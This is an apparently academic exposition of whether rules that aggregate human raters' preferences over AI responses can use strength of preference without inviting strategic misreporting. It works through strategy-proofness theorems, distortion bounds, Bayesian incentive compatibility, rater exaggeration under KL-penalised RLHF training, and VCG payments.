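With only two responses, no continuity condition is necessary. Every rater wants as much probability as possible on the response she prefers, however strongly she prefers it. If two reports with the same ranking led to different probabilities, any rater with that ranking would choose the more favourable report, whether or not it was accurate. A strategy-proof rule for a single comparison between two responses therefore can't use strength of preference, whether or not it picks at random.

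### Is uniform continuity a reasonable requirement?

Ehlers and colleagues defend continuity by arguing that small changes in what people report shouldn't change the outcome dramatically. They find it unattractive that a slight mistake can greatly change the quadratic lottery when all utilities are near zero.

Carroll calls uniform continuity a strong requirement. He points out that if it also applied to changes that alter the ranking, the rule would have to give the same lottery whatever a rater reported. Every ranking can be represented by utilities arbitrarily close to zero, so all of these utilities would have to lead to the same lottery. Even a dictatorship would violate the condition, since changing the dictator's utilities from (0.02, 0.01, 0) to (0.01, 0.02, 0) changes the winner. Ehlers and colleagues avoid this by applying the condition separately to each ranking.

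Heo and Manjunath say the condition is strong because utilities have no fixed scale and can shrink toward zero. On a scale with fixed ends, utilities can't shrink this way, and the quadratic lottery is very smooth. When t changes, no probability changes by more than half that amount. So the third theorem gives little reason to convert ratings on such a scale to rankings.

Heo and Manjunath replace uniform continuity with a milder condition that applies only after everyone's utilities are put on a common scale. They study three people who receive three objects by lottery, one object each. They show that a strategy-proof rule must use only rankings if it meets this condition and two others. One is efficiency, which means that no other allocation would raise anyone's expected utility without lowering someone else's. The other is non-bossiness, which means that a person can't change what others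 receive without changing what she receives. Whether the result holds for more than three people is an open question.

Their result comes closer to justifying rankings than the third theorem of Ehlers and colleagues does, but it concerns a different problem. It is about people who each receive their own object, so three people with different favourites can all get them, whereas raters all get the same response. The result also relies on a strong efficiency condition, which the quadratic lottery fails even with a single rater, because she would rather have her favourite for certain.

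Carroll's own defence of rankings starts from raters who don't fully know their strength of preference. Rater 1 might be sure that she prefers A to B but unsure whether B deserves a 6 or a 4, and she might change her mind if she knew what rater 2 had noticed about it. Carroll requires that honesty remain best for a rater even after she learns the others' private information, however that information affects her strength of preference. He proves that if a developer's goal depends only on rankings and some rule can achieve it under this condition, then a rule that asks only for rankings can achieve it too. The proof assumes that raters have strict preferences, but the effect of others' information can be arbitrarily small. This setting fits the rating of AI responses fairly well, since a second rater may spot an error that the first one missed. The result doesn't help a developer who wants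 the response with the highest total utility, because that goal depends on strength of preference.

### Hylland's theorem

The quadratic lottery fails unanimity, which follows from a general theorem. In an unpublished 1980 paper, the economist Aanund Hylland proved that when there are at least three responses, only random dictatorships are both strategy-proof and unanimous. His theorem covers rules that take full cardinal reports and use chance in any way. Dutta, Peters and Sen (2007), in *Strategy-proof cardinal decision schemes*, state it for raters who each have a single favourite and utilities from 0 to 1.

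A random dictatorship uses only each rater's favourite, which is even less information than a ranking provides. In the running example, equal weights give A, B and C a one-third chance each, and the raters' opinions of their middle responses have no effect. Dutta and colleagues illustrate the drawback with 1,000 voters and 1,001 alternatives. Each voter has a different favourite, and all of them put the remaining alternative second. A random dictatorship never picks that alternative, although it is the obvious compromise.

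They also explain why cardinal reports make the theorem hard to prove. Under a strategy-proof rule based on rankings, swapping two neighbouring responses in a rater's ranking changes only the probabilities of those two. When raters submit numbers, changing one number could alter the probability of every response. In the quadratic lottery, for instance, raising t changes all three probabilities.

### The proof for two raters

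In their proof, Dutta and colleagues consider raters who are nearly indifferent between two responses. With three responses, A, B and C, suppose that rater 1's favourite is A and rater 2's is B. Rater 2 values B at 1, A at 1 − η, where η is a small number, and C at 0.

Rater 2 could make A win for certain by claiming it was her favourite, because the rule satisfies unanimity. That would be worth 1 − η to her, so reporting honestly must be worth at least as much. C's probability can therefore be at most η. As η approaches zero, the probability that A or B wins approaches one.

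Let λ be A's probability in this limit. This probability can't depend on how rater 1 values B and C, because when only A and B can be picked, she wants A to be as likely as possible and would report whichever numbers achieved that.

Dutta and colleagues then argue that A's probability is also λ if rater 1 is the one who is nearly indifferent between A and B. They also show that λ is the same for every pair of favourites. If rater 1 could secure a higher probability for A than for C, she would claim to favour A when she really liked C slightly more.

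The remaining step is to show that C can't win when it is neither rater's favourite. Suppose it can. Under a strategy-proof rule, raising the value a rater reports for a response never lowers its probability of winning, so C still has a positive probability when both raters value it at nearly 1. Let a, b and c be the limiting probabilities of A, B and C as both raters' values for C approach 1.

Now suppose rater 1's true favourite is C, A is almost as good, and B is worth nothing to her. Rater 2 still favours B, with C close behind. If rater 1 is honest, C wins with probability λ and B wins otherwise. If she claims to favour A, with C close behind, A or C wins with probability a + c, and she likes them about equally. Honesty is therefore her best choice only if λ ≥ a + c.

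The same reasoning applies to rater 2 if her true favourite is C, B is almost as good and A is worth nothing, while rater 1 favours A with C close behind. It gives 1 − λ ≥ b + c. Adding the two inequalities,

1 ≥ a + b + 2c.

But a, b and c add up to 1, so the right-hand side is 1 + c, and c must be zero.

So only the two favourites can win. Rater 1 wants A to be as likely as possible and rater 2 wants the same for B, so the rest of their numbers can't affect the probabilities. A wins with probability λ and B with probability 1 − λ, which is a random dictatorship. Dutta and colleagues extend the result to larger panels by adding one rater at a time. They treat two raters as one person who submits the same report twice, apply the theorem to the smaller panel, and divide that person's weight between the two.

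### A gap in the proof

John Hegeman found a mistake in the claim that A's probability is λ whichever rater is nearly indifferent, and Dutta, Peters and Sen (2008) published an erratum, also titled *Strategy-proof cardinal decision schemes*. In their original argument, they let each rater approach indifference in turn and assumed that the order makes no difference, which isn't justified unless the rule is continuous or meets some similar condition.

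The end of the proof depends on this claim. Each rater's inequality comes from a case in which the other rater is nearly indifferent. If A's limiting probability differed between the two cases, the left-hand sides would not have to add up to 1, and C might win.

The erratum proves half of the claim, namely that A's probability is no higher when rater 1 is the nearly indifferent one. Dutta and colleagues could prove the other half only with an extra assumption, such as that a response can't win if every rater puts it last. They say they don't know whether the proof needs this assumption.

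Hylland proved the theorem differently, and *The structure of decision schemes with cardinal preferences* (Nandeibam, 2013) gives another proof, which also allows raters to be indifferent between responses. In both proofs, a group's power is the probability that its favourite wins when all its members share that favourite and everyone else shares another. Strategy-proofness and unanimity imply that this power is the same for every pair of responses, and that a group's power is the sum of its members' powers. Each rater's power is then her chance of being the dictator.

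The theorem depends on exact unanimity. Suppose a rule draws a rater at random and takes her favourite 99% of the time, but uses the quadratic lottery on her ratings the other 1%. No rater can gain by misreporting, the rule uses strength of preference, and a response that is everyone's favourite wins at least 99.25% of the time. However, strength of preference has only a hundredth of the effect it has under the quadratic lottery alone, and a rater who lies loses only a hundredth as much. A developer can come as close to unanimity as she likes, but only by making strength of preference matter very little.

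### Rating scales with fixed steps

The two-rater proof needs raters who are almost indifferent between two responses. On a scale from 0 to 10 in whole points, the smallest difference between a favourite and the next response is one point. Dutta and colleagues therefore ask what happens when any two unequal utilities must differ by at least a fixed amount η. *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes* (Dutta, Peters and Sen, 2005), a working-paper version, is even closer to a rating scale because it allows only utilities that are whole multiples of η.

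Other rules then become possible. Their example has two raters and three responses. If the raters share a favourite, it wins. If not, each favourite wins with probability one half, unless the third response is a compromise, meaning that both raters give it at least half the maximum score and neither favourite is better than it for both of them. A compromise gets a small probability, taken equally from the two favourites.

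Suppose one rater gives A, B and C scores of 10, 6 and 0, and the other gives them 0, 7 and 10. With steps of one point, B can win with probability 1/11, and A and C with probability 5/11 each. The first rater then gets an expected utility of 56/11, or about 5.09. If she lowered her score for B to 4, B would have no chance of winning and she would get 5. A rater who truly valued B at 4 would get 5 by reporting 4 and about 4.91 by reporting 6. The rule is unanimous and strategy-proof, and it uses strength of preference.

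Giving the compromise a higher probability would reward a different lie. Keep the other rater's scores, but suppose that the first rater now values B at 10, A at 9 and C at 0. If she is honest, B and C each win half the time, since both raters prefer B to A, and this is worth 5 to her. If she claims to favour A and to like B nearly as much, A wins with probability 5/11 and B with probability 1/11, which is also worth (45 + 10)/11 = 5. She would gain from this lie if the rule gave the compromise any more probability.

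In general, the compromise can have a probability of at most η/(1 + η) under this rule, where η is the step as a share of the whole scale:

| Scale | Step | Highest probability of the compromise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 1/4 | 20% |
| 0 to 10 | 1/10 | 9.1% |
| 0 to 100 | 1/100 | 1.0% |

Dutta and colleagues show something similar for any sequence of strategy-proof and unanimous rules on ever finer scales. If the rules' results for the raters' given opinions approach a limit, that limit is the result of a random dictatorship. The limiting rule is also strategy-proof and unanimous on all the scales at once, so Hylland's theorem should apply. But the limiting rule covers only utilities that are fractions, and Dutta and colleagues rely on their own proof to extend the theorem to this case. Because of the gap in that proof, this result is less secure than Hylland's theorem.

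They don't know how much probability a strategy-proof rule could give to compromises on a scale with a given step size. They suspect that few strategy-proof rules other than random dictatorships exist when there are four or more responses.

A developer can't create this opportunity just by offering raters fewer boxes, because the grid applies to the raters' true utilities. On a form with eleven boxes, the rater who favours B might still value A at 9.6. Claiming to favour A would then give her (48 + 10)/11, or about 5.27, instead of 5, so she would gain by lying. The rule is safe only if raters can't tell responses apart more finely than the scale allows.

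## How much total utility do strategy-proof rules lose?

In the three-rater example, B has the highest total, 16. Each response happens to be one rater's favourite, so a random dictatorship with equal weights picks each a third of the time. Its expected total is (15 + 16 + 10)/3, or about 13.67, which is 85% of the maximum. A developer who ignored the ratings and drew a response at random would get the same expected total.

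A random dictatorship can do far worse on other ratings. In Dutta and colleagues' example, 1,000 voters have different favourites but share a second choice. If they value that shared response almost as highly as their favourites, and everything else at almost nothing, that response's total utility is nearly 1,000 times that of any response the rule can pick. Researchers therefore usually judge a rule by its approximation ratio, the smallest share of the highest possible total that it achieves on any set of ratings.

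A strategy-proof rule that uses only rankings loses utility for two reasons. The rankings don't show how much raters value the responses they place in the middle, and the rule can't make full use of the rankings without giving a rater a reason to lie.

### Separating the two losses

Suppose the three raters are honest, but the developer sees only their rankings. C's total must be 10, since one rater puts it first and the others put it last. B's total is between 10 and 20, depending on how much rater 1 likes it. Two raters put A in the middle, so its total is between 10 and 30.

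If the developer picks A, the worst case is that A has 10 and B has 20, so A guarantees only half of the best total. B guarantees only a third. A lottery with a 4/7 chance of A and a 3/7 chance of B guarantees 5/7, or 71%, whatever the middle ratings are. The table compares these choices with two strategy-proof rules:

| | A | B | C | Expected total, true ratings | Guaranteed share of best total |
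|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single choice | 1 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 50% |
| Best lottery | 4/7 | 3/7 | 0 | 15.43 | 71% |
| Majority vote between two random responses | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 15.33 | 67% |
| Uniform random dictatorship | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 13.67 | 56% |

For these rankings, most of the loss comes from the developer not knowing the ratings. Keeping raters honest lowers the guarantee by only another 4 or 5 points if she uses the majority vote, but by about 16 if she uses the random dictatorship.

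### What rankings cost when raters are honest

In 2006, the computer scientists Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced a measure of the first loss, which they named distortion. Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021), in *Distortion in Social Choice Problems*, survey the results that followed. The distortion of a rule is the worst-case value of

(highest total utility of any response) / (total utility of the rule's choice).

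If the rule picks by lottery, the denominator is the rule's expected total utility. A distortion of 4 means that the rule may achieve as little as a quarter of the best total, so distortion is one divided by the approximation ratio.

Much of this work uses a different scale, on which each rater's utilities add up to 1. *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* (2023) points out that this amounts to normalising each rater's utilities before adding them across raters. Rater 1's utilities of 10, 6 and 0 become 0.625, 0.375 and 0.

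On this scale, a rule that uses only rankings can pick the response with the lower total utility even when there are only two responses. Suppose half the raters slightly prefer A and value both responses at about 1/2, while the other half value B at 1 and A at 0. The rankings are evenly split, so the rule may pick A, although B's total is about three times as high. This can't happen on the scale used in the three-rater example, so bounds for the two scales are not directly comparable.

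With m responses and n raters, the rule that picks the response with the most first places has a distortion of at most m². The winner has at least n/m first places, and a rater's favourite is worth at least 1/m to her, so the winner's total is at least n/m². No response can total more than n. Anshelevich and colleagues report that no deterministic rule has a distortion of lower order than m².

The Borda count has no finite bound. Suppose three raters rank four responses B, A, C, D; C, A, D, B; and D, A, B, C. A wins with 6 points to 4 for each of the others, even if each rater places almost no value on any response but her favourite.

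Using chance reduces distortion a great deal. A rule by Craig Boutilier and colleagues tosses a coin. On heads, it gives every response an equal chance of being picked. On tails, it makes each response's chance proportional to a score that gives 1 point for each first place, 1/2 for each second, 1/3 for each third and so on. The rule's distortion is of order √m · log m. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) gives the best possible orders as √m for rules that use chance and m² for those that don't.

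A developer can also compute the best lottery for the rankings she has received. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022) does this in an example with three raters and three responses, reducing the distortion from 1.91 to 1.54.

All of these guarantees need a common scale. Lee (2019) shows in *Maximization of Relative Social Welfare on Truthful Cardinal Voting Schemes* that, without one, a rule that uses only rankings can't guarantee more than about 1/m of the best total, which a random draw also achieves. Suppose there are m responses and m raters, and each rater ranks a different response first. One rater cares strongly about her favourite, and the others don't care about any response. The rule can't identify that rater from the rankings.

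The guarantees are much better if a rater's dissatisfaction with a response behaves like a distance, for example between the response and her ideal one. The aim is then to minimise the total distance. Even with honest raters, no deterministic rule that uses only rankings can guarantee a total of less than 3 times the minimum. With n raters, uniform random dictatorship, which is strategy-proof, guarantees an expected total of at most 3 − 2/n times the minimum.

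To see why, let O be the response with the smallest total distance, and suppose the rule draws rater i. Her favourite is no farther from her than O is. Any other rater can reach that favourite by going through O and then rater i, which adds at most twice rater i's distance from O to the other rater's own distance from O. If we counted this extra distance for all n raters, it would average twice the minimum total over all possible draws, giving a bound of 3 times the minimum. The drawn rater needs no detour, so the bound falls to 3 − 2/n times the minimum.

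*Randomized Social Choice Functions Under Metric Preferences* (2015) concludes that rankings are often enough in such settings, without collecting complex numerical information. This is a stronger case for rankings than any result on the utility scales, but it depends on the geometry. We also can't infer much about the share of utility lost from a factor of 3 in distance, because that share depends on how quickly a rater's utility falls with distance.

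### Strategy-proof rules with many responses

Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen also require the rule to be strategy-proof. When each rater's utilities run from 0 to 1, a random draw and a random dictatorship both have approximation ratios of order 1/m. A majority vote between two random responses, which did well earlier, has a ratio of only order 1/m².

They improve on this with a simple rule. Three quarters of the time, it picks one of the m responses at random. Otherwise, it picks a rater at random, then picks at random from her top √m (rounded down) responses. This guarantees at least 0.37/m^(3/4) of the highest possible total utility.

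For a rule like this, the worst case has every rating close to 0 or 1, which simplifies the proof. Let A be the response with the highest total.

- If A's total is at most 2n/m^(1/4), the random draw suffices, because the average response has a total of at least n/m.
- If all the ratings together add up to at least n·m^(1/4)/2, the random draw again suffices, because the average response is then fairly good.
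- In the remaining case, many raters like A, and few raters like more than √m responses. At least a share 1.48/m^(1/4) of the raters must therefore have A among their top √m. Drawing a rater and then one of these responses yields A with probability at least 1.48/m^(3/4), and the rule does this a quarter of the time.

The 0.37/m^(3/4) guarantee, where m is the number of responses, matters only when there are very many responses. A random draw guarantees 1/m, which is higher until m reaches 54. With 100 responses, a random draw guarantees 1% and the other rule guarantees 1.2%.

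Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen also describe ratings on which every strategy-proof rule that uses only rankings does badly. In their construction with 1,000 responses, 999 raters each value a different response highly and the rest at almost nothing, and all of them rank response A last. Another 100 raters each value about ten responses highly, with little overlap between raters, and value A only slightly less. A's total utility is about 100, while no other response has much more than 2.

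To achieve a high total, a rule must pick A often, which no strategy-proof rule can do. By Gibbard's theorem, a strategy-proof rule is a mixture of rules that use one rater's ballot and rules that choose between two fixed responses. If the rule treats all responses alike, a random pair includes A only 0.2% of the time. A randomly drawn rater is one of A's supporters about 9% of the time, and even then A's chance is at most 1 in 11, because she prefers ten other responses to A. If A were more likely to be picked than one of those ten, she would swap the two on her ballot. The rule therefore achieves only about 3% of the best total on these ratings. In general, the upper bound on this fraction is of order 1/m^(2/3).

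The swapping argument also holds for rules that use strength of preference, so the bound covers rules that apply something like the quadratic lottery to one random rater.

Lee later found a rule that reaches this bound to within a constant factor. Half the time it picks a random rater's favourite, and otherwise it picks at random from a random rater's top m^(1/3) responses. Lee claims that no strategy-proof rule of any kind can do better, but he assumes that every strategy-proof rule is ordinal, and the quadratic lottery is a counterexample. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen leave open whether a rule that combines several raters' strengths of preference could beat the bound.

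Their one limit for all strategy-proof rules is much weaker. No such rule can guarantee 94% of the best total. The proof uses three raters, whose ratings on the ten-point scale are:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 7 | 10 | 0 |
| Rater 2 | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| Rater 3 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 23 | 20 | 10 |

To achieve 94% of 23, a rule must pick A at least 54% of the time, so rater 1's expected utility is at most 8.38. If she claims that A is worth almost nothing to her, B has the highest reported total. To achieve 94% of that total, the rule must pick B often enough that her expected utility is at least 8.8. She gains by lying, so the rule isn't strategy-proof.

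If raters may value two responses equally, Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen prove a stronger bound, of order log log m / log m, for every strategy-proof rule. The bound applies only when there are far more responses than raters.

### The case of three responses

Developers usually compare a handful of responses, and formulas for very large m say little about that. With three responses and many raters, Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen obtain much sharper results:

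| Strategy-proof rules | Best approximation ratio |
|---|---|
| Rankings only, consulting one random rater | 0.610 to 0.611 |
| Rankings only | 0.616 to 0.641 |
| Ratings, consulting one random rater | above 0.660, at most 0.750 |

In the worst case, random dictatorship achieves only about 0.5 of the maximum total utility. This happens when half the raters favour one response, half favour another, and everyone likes a third almost as much as their favourite.

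The rule behind the 0.610 figure picks a random rater's favourite response 49% of the time and otherwise picks one of her top two at random. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen reach 0.616 by adding a 5.7% chance of a majority vote between two random responses. They found the probabilities by trial and error, then verified the guarantees by solving optimisation problems on a computer.

The rule that exceeds 0.660 picks a random rater's favourite 29% of the time and applies Feige and Tennenholtz's quadratic lottery to a random rater's ratings 71% of the time. The lottery alone achieves about 0.618. The combined rule gives a rater's middle response a chance of about 35% if she likes it almost as much as her favourite, but about 12% if she finds it nearly worthless. The 0.610 rule must give it about 26% in both cases because her ranking is the same.

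So a strategy-proof rule can do better with ratings than with rankings alone, even if the developer cares only about the worst case. The proven advantage is small, though. The rule that uses ratings guarantees 4.4 percentage points more than the best known rule that uses only rankings, and about 2 points more than any such rule could. Much better rules might be possible, since the only known ceiling for rules that combine several raters' ratings is 0.94.

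A rule with a better guarantee can still do worse on some sets of ratings. On the original three-rater example, the rule that guarantees 0.660 has an expected total of about 13.95, compared with 15.33 for the majority vote between two random responses.

For a panel of exactly three raters, that majority vote guarantees two thirds of the highest possible total utility. No other strategy-proof rule that uses only rankings can guarantee more, as the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B show. They favour no response, so a rule that treats all raters alike and all responses alike must give each response a one-third chance. But if rater 3 likes A almost as much as C, and the other two raters find their middle responses nearly worthless, A's total is close to 20 and the others' are close to 10. The expected total is then about 13.3 out of 20.

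### When honesty only has to be best on average

Rules that only have to be Bayesian incentive compatible can make more use of strength of preference. *Ordinal Versus Cardinal Voting Rules* (Kim, 2013) gives conditions under which such a rule beats every rule that uses only rankings.

The result requires at least three responses and at least five raters, whose utilities are independent draws from the same distribution. Before anyone reports, every response must be equally likely to be popular, and the raters must know all this. Kim extends the result to panels of two or four raters, but not three, if the middle response is, on average, worth no more than halfway between the best and the worst.

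Kim's example has two raters and three responses. Each rater values her favourite response at 1, her worst at 0, and her middle one at a number drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. Among rules that use only rankings, the Borda count gives the highest expected total utility, 114/72, or about 1.58.

Under Kim's rule, each rater also reports whether her middle response is worth at least 0.71. That response gets 0.85 points if she says yes and 0.35 if she says no. Her favourite gets 1 point, her worst response gets 0, and the response with the highest total wins. Saying yes makes her middle response more likely to win, but makes both her favourite and her worst response less likely to win. The gain and the loss balance when the middle response is worth 0.71 to her, so she prefers to say yes if it is worth more and no if it is worth less.

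The expected total rises to 117/72, or about 1.63. Always choosing the response with the highest true total would give 118/72, so this rule recovers three quarters of what the Borda count loses.

Even the Borda count is Bayesian incentive compatible here, although rater 2 could manipulate it in the earlier example. This is because a rater who doesn't know which responses are popular can't tell which rival to push down. Kim shows that the Borda count is no longer incentive compatible if B and C are known to be popular. A rater who likes A best and B almost as much would then claim to prefer B to A, to keep C from winning.

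The assumption that all responses look alike in advance is therefore a serious limitation. Raters read the responses before rating them and can often guess which ones others will like. Kim cites a theorem by Dipjyoti Majumdar and Arunava Sen that shows how exceptional the assumption is. If raters may hold any ranking, then for almost all independent beliefs, a deterministic and unanimous rule that uses only rankings is Bayesian incentive compatible only if it is a dictatorship.

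Rules that use raters' strength of preference can't recover the whole loss either. Kikuchi and Koriyama (2023), in *A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility*, call a rule efficient if no other rule would raise one rater's expected utility without lowering another's. They prove that only a dictatorship is both efficient and Bayesian incentive compatible, even if raters' opinions are correlated.

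An efficient rule must maximise a weighted sum of utilities. Unless one rater has all the weight, some rater has a positive weight of at most half, and she gains by raising her favourite response to the top of the scale and lowering her least favourite to the bottom. Like Dasgupta and Maskin's example of exaggeration, this proof assumes that honest raters sometimes leave part of the scale unused. But Kikuchi and Koriyama cite earlier work by Tilman Börgers and Peter Postl, who reached the same conclusion for two raters who rank three responses in opposite orders, where only the value of the middle response varies.

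These results are compatible with Kim's, because Kim's rule does better than rankings but is not fully efficient. With only two responses and independent raters, no Bayesian incentive compatible rule does better than a weighted majority vote, so the advantage over rankings disappears.

Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein showed that linking many decisions can bring the outcome close to efficiency. Each rater's reports across the decisions have to match the known distribution of preferences, so a rater who exaggerates in one decision has to hold back in another. A labeler who rates hundreds of prompts is in a somewhat similar position. But the theorem applies to independent copies of the same decision, whereas prompts differ, and a developer rarely knows how strong a labeler's preferences ought to be across a batch.

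## Is adding up the raters' utilities ruled out?

No strategy-proof rule can choose by adding up raters' utilities if there are three or more responses, raters care about the outcome and may hold any preferences, and no money changes hands. Dropping any of these conditions can remove the obstacle. With two responses and a scale with fixed ends, a majority vote picks the highest total and nobody gains by lying. If raters pay for their influence, a strategy-proof rule can pick the highest total among any number of responses. A rater with no interest in the outcome has no reason to misreport.

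The short proof already rules out picking the highest total without using chance, because the totals can change while every ranking stays the same. Ehlers and colleagues show that the most natural versions of two alternatives also fail: turning the totals into probabilities, and requiring only that honesty be best on average.

### Choosing in proportion to total utility

Suppose a rule picks each response with probability proportional to its total. In the three-rater example the totals are 15, 16 and 10, so it picks A 37% of the time, B 39% and C 24%.

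The earlier result about continuity shows that this rule isn't strategy-proof. A small change in a rater's numbers changes the probabilities only slightly, and a strategy-proof rule with this property would have to ignore the unit of her scale. Under this rule, the unit matters. If rater 1 doubles her numbers to 20, 12 and 0, A's probability rises to 44% and C's falls to 18%. Her preferences over lotteries are the same as before, but her expected utility on her original scale rises from 6 to 6.7. Doubling changes the probabilities unless a rater already divides her points among the responses in the same proportions as everyone else combined.

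A developer could prevent doubling by fixing the ends of the scale, but the rule still fails (author's calculation). If rater 2 lowers A from 2 to 0, the totals become 13, 16 and 10, and her expected utility rises from 4.63 to 4.77. In general, if a rater values a response at u and reports x for it, her expected utility is

(K + ux)/(L + x),

where K and L don't depend on x. As x increases, this expression always rises, always falls or stays the same. She therefore does best with a 10 or a 0, unless the response is worth exactly as much to her as the lottery over the others. By coincidence, rater 1 is in that position. Her expected utility is 6 whatever she reports for B.

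### Choosing the highest total when honesty only has to be best on average

Ehlers and colleagues also prove that picking the response with the highest total utility isn't Bayesian incentive compatible. They assume that a rater may have any utilities between zero and a common maximum, as long as no two responses have the same utility. They also assume that her beliefs about the other raters don't depend on her own utilities, and that she gives some probability to every range of utilities the others could have but none to any exact combination.

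A rater might value A at 5 and everything else at almost 0, on a scale that runs to 10. If she reports these values honestly, A wins unless the other raters' combined scores put a rival more than about 5 points ahead of it. If she doubles her numbers, A also wins when the top rival's lead is between about 5 and 10 points. She thinks this could happen, so by her own estimate doubling makes A more likely to win.

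That contradicts the Bayesian version of the continuity theorem, which concerns the probabilities a rater expects when she averages over the others' reports. If the rule is Bayesian incentive compatible and these probabilities change continuously with her utilities, they can't depend on the unit of her scale. Ehlers and colleagues check that they do change continuously. A small change in her utilities slightly shifts the boundary between the situations where A wins and those where it loses, and her beliefs don't concentrate probability on that boundary.

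The same proof covers weighted totals if at least two raters have positive weight. If only one rater has positive weight, the rule is a dictatorship, so doubling her numbers does not change the result.

The rater in this proof leaves half the scale unused. On a scale with fixed ends she would already have to give A a 10, so the proof doesn't apply. Picking the highest total can still fail, as it does in Kim's example with two raters and random utilities from 0 to 1 (author's calculation). Suppose the other rater is honest and the rule breaks ties at random. A rater who values her middle response at t and reports s then has an expected utility of

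(4.5 + t + s(2t − 1.5))/6.

This is a straight line in s, so she wants to report the highest number her ranking allows if t is above 0.75, and the lowest possible if t is below 0.75. A rater with a true value of 0.6 gets 0.82 by reporting honestly and almost 0.85 by reporting a number close to 0.

### Training a model on summed rewards

In RLHF, the developer usually rewards the model for responses that raters like and penalises it for moving away from its starting point. Suppose the starting model gives response y a probability q(y), and R(y) is the total reward that the raters report for it. Training then looks for the probabilities p(y) that maximise

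(expected total reward) − b × (distance from the starting model).

The usual measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(p(y)/q(y)) under the new probabilities. The number b sets how heavily the penalty counts. At the best solution, R(y) − b·log(p(y)/q(y)) is the same for every response, since otherwise it would pay to shift some probability from one response to another. It follows that

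p(y) = q(y)·exp(R(y)/b)/Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024), in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, use the same formula for a model that several advertisers want to influence.

A rater's gain from misreporting follows from it (author's calculation). If she raises her reported reward for y by a small amount, the probability of y rises at the rate p(y)(1 − p(y))/b, and the probability of any other response z falls at the rate p(y)p(z)/b. If u is her true utility, her expected utility changes at the rate

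p(y)(u(y) − average u)/b,

where "average u" is her expected utility from the model as it stands. She gains by overstating every response that is better than this average and understating every response that is worse.

Raising her report for y also never changes whether y is better or worse than the average, because it only moves the average toward u(y). So if she knows what the others report, she loses nothing by moving her report to one end of the scale. An honest report for a middle response is best only when that response is worth exactly the average, and then any other report does equally well.

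Divide the ratings in the three-rater example by 10, set b to 0.5, and let the starting model give the three responses equal probabilities. With honest reports, training produces a model that gives A 39% of the time, B 47% and C 14%. The table shows what each rater can gain if the other two are honest:

| | Expected utility if honest | True value of middle response | Best report for it | Expected utility after lying |
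|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 0.669 | 0.6 (B) | 0 | 0.703 |
| Rater 2 | 0.549 | 0.2 (A) | 0 | 0.600 |
| Rater 3 | 0.258 | 0.3 (A) | 1 | 0.281 |

Rater 3 does the opposite of the other two. Her favourite, C, has little chance, so she overstates A to keep B from winning.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, reach similar conclusions for groups that share a model. Each group reports a reward model, which gives every response a number. If a group's true rewards are all above zero and not all equal, it can gain by misreporting them, no matter what the other groups report. When the scale fixes only the highest reward, the group can do this by reporting a lower reward for its least favourite response.

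Sun and colleagues give a condition under which a group whose lowest reward is zero can gain by lying about its rewards. The condition applies to many smooth penalties besides the Kullback-Leibler divergence. With that divergence and a fixed highest reward, it holds whenever some response has a reward strictly between the ends of the scale and different from the group's average. They argue that the condition is very likely to hold in practice.

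They also simulated misreporting with Llama 2 7B, a small open language model. In one task, one group was represented by a reward model for harmlessness and the other by a reward model for humour. In a second task, the two reward models scored the quality and the faithfulness of summaries. A group could claim more members than it had, or exaggerate the difference between its own rewards and the other group's. Either kind of misreporting gave the group a model it preferred.

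Sun and colleagues saved computation by choosing the final model from a limited set of blends instead of training a new one for every report. The simulation shows that exaggerating can benefit a rater when the reward models are real, but no people took part, so it can't show how often people would exaggerate.

### Overstatement and approval voting

A rater who uses only the ends of the scale is in effect casting an approval ballot. In approval voting, each voter marks as many candidates as she likes, and the candidate with the most marks wins. Under penalised training, a strategic rater "approves" the responses she prefers to the model's average output.

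The economists Matías Núñez and Jean-François Laslier studied this kind of overstatement in large elections. They found that range voting and approval voting are equivalent when voters are strategic, so the grades between the two extremes make no difference.

Small panels can be different, because a score in the middle can serve a rater better than a 0 or a 10. Suppose rater 1 isn't sure whether the other two have given their original scores or have rated A, B and C at (0, 8, 10) and (0, 9, 10). If the rule picks the highest total, A wins in the first case only if she gives B less than 5. In the second case A can't win, and B beats C only if she gives B more than 3. Giving B a 4 gets her the best possible winner in both cases, while a 0 fails in the second and a 10 fails in the first. Under penalised training, a rater who is unsure about the others can also find a number in the middle a useful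 hedge.

Strategic ballots that use only the ends of the scale still contain some cardinal information. Two raters with the ranking A, B, C may cast different ballots because one values B at 9 and the other at 1. But the ballots also depend on what each rater expects the others to do. In the example, Rater 3 gives A a 10 only because her favourite is unlikely to win, so a developer would be wrong to read that score as strong support.

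### Charging raters for their influence

Charging raters money removes their incentive to exaggerate. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rule picks the response with the highest total reported utility and charges each rater for the loss that her report causes the others. Her charge is the highest total the others could have had without her report, minus the total they get from the winning response.

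Suppose that each point in the three-rater example is worth one dollar to the rater who reports it. B wins with 16.

| | Others' totals for A, B, C | Their best total | Their total at B | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 5, 10, 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Rater 2 | 13, 6, 10 | 13 | 6 | 7 |
| Rater 3 | 12, 16, 0 | 16 | 16 | 0 |

Without rater 2, A would win. Rater 2 pays the 7 dollars that the other two lose when B wins instead. This leaves her with 10 − 7 = 3 dollars, more than the 2 she would get from A.

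Rater 1 can no longer gain from her usual lie. If she lowers B from 6 to 4, A wins, but the others then get 5 instead of 10. She pays that difference of 5 and is left with 5, whereas she gets 6 by scoring honestly.

This works whatever the others report. After the charge, a rater is left with

(her value for the winner) + (the others' reported total for the winner) − (the others' best total without her).

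She can't influence the last term. If she reports her true values, the rule maximises the sum of the first two, so it chooses exactly what she wants.

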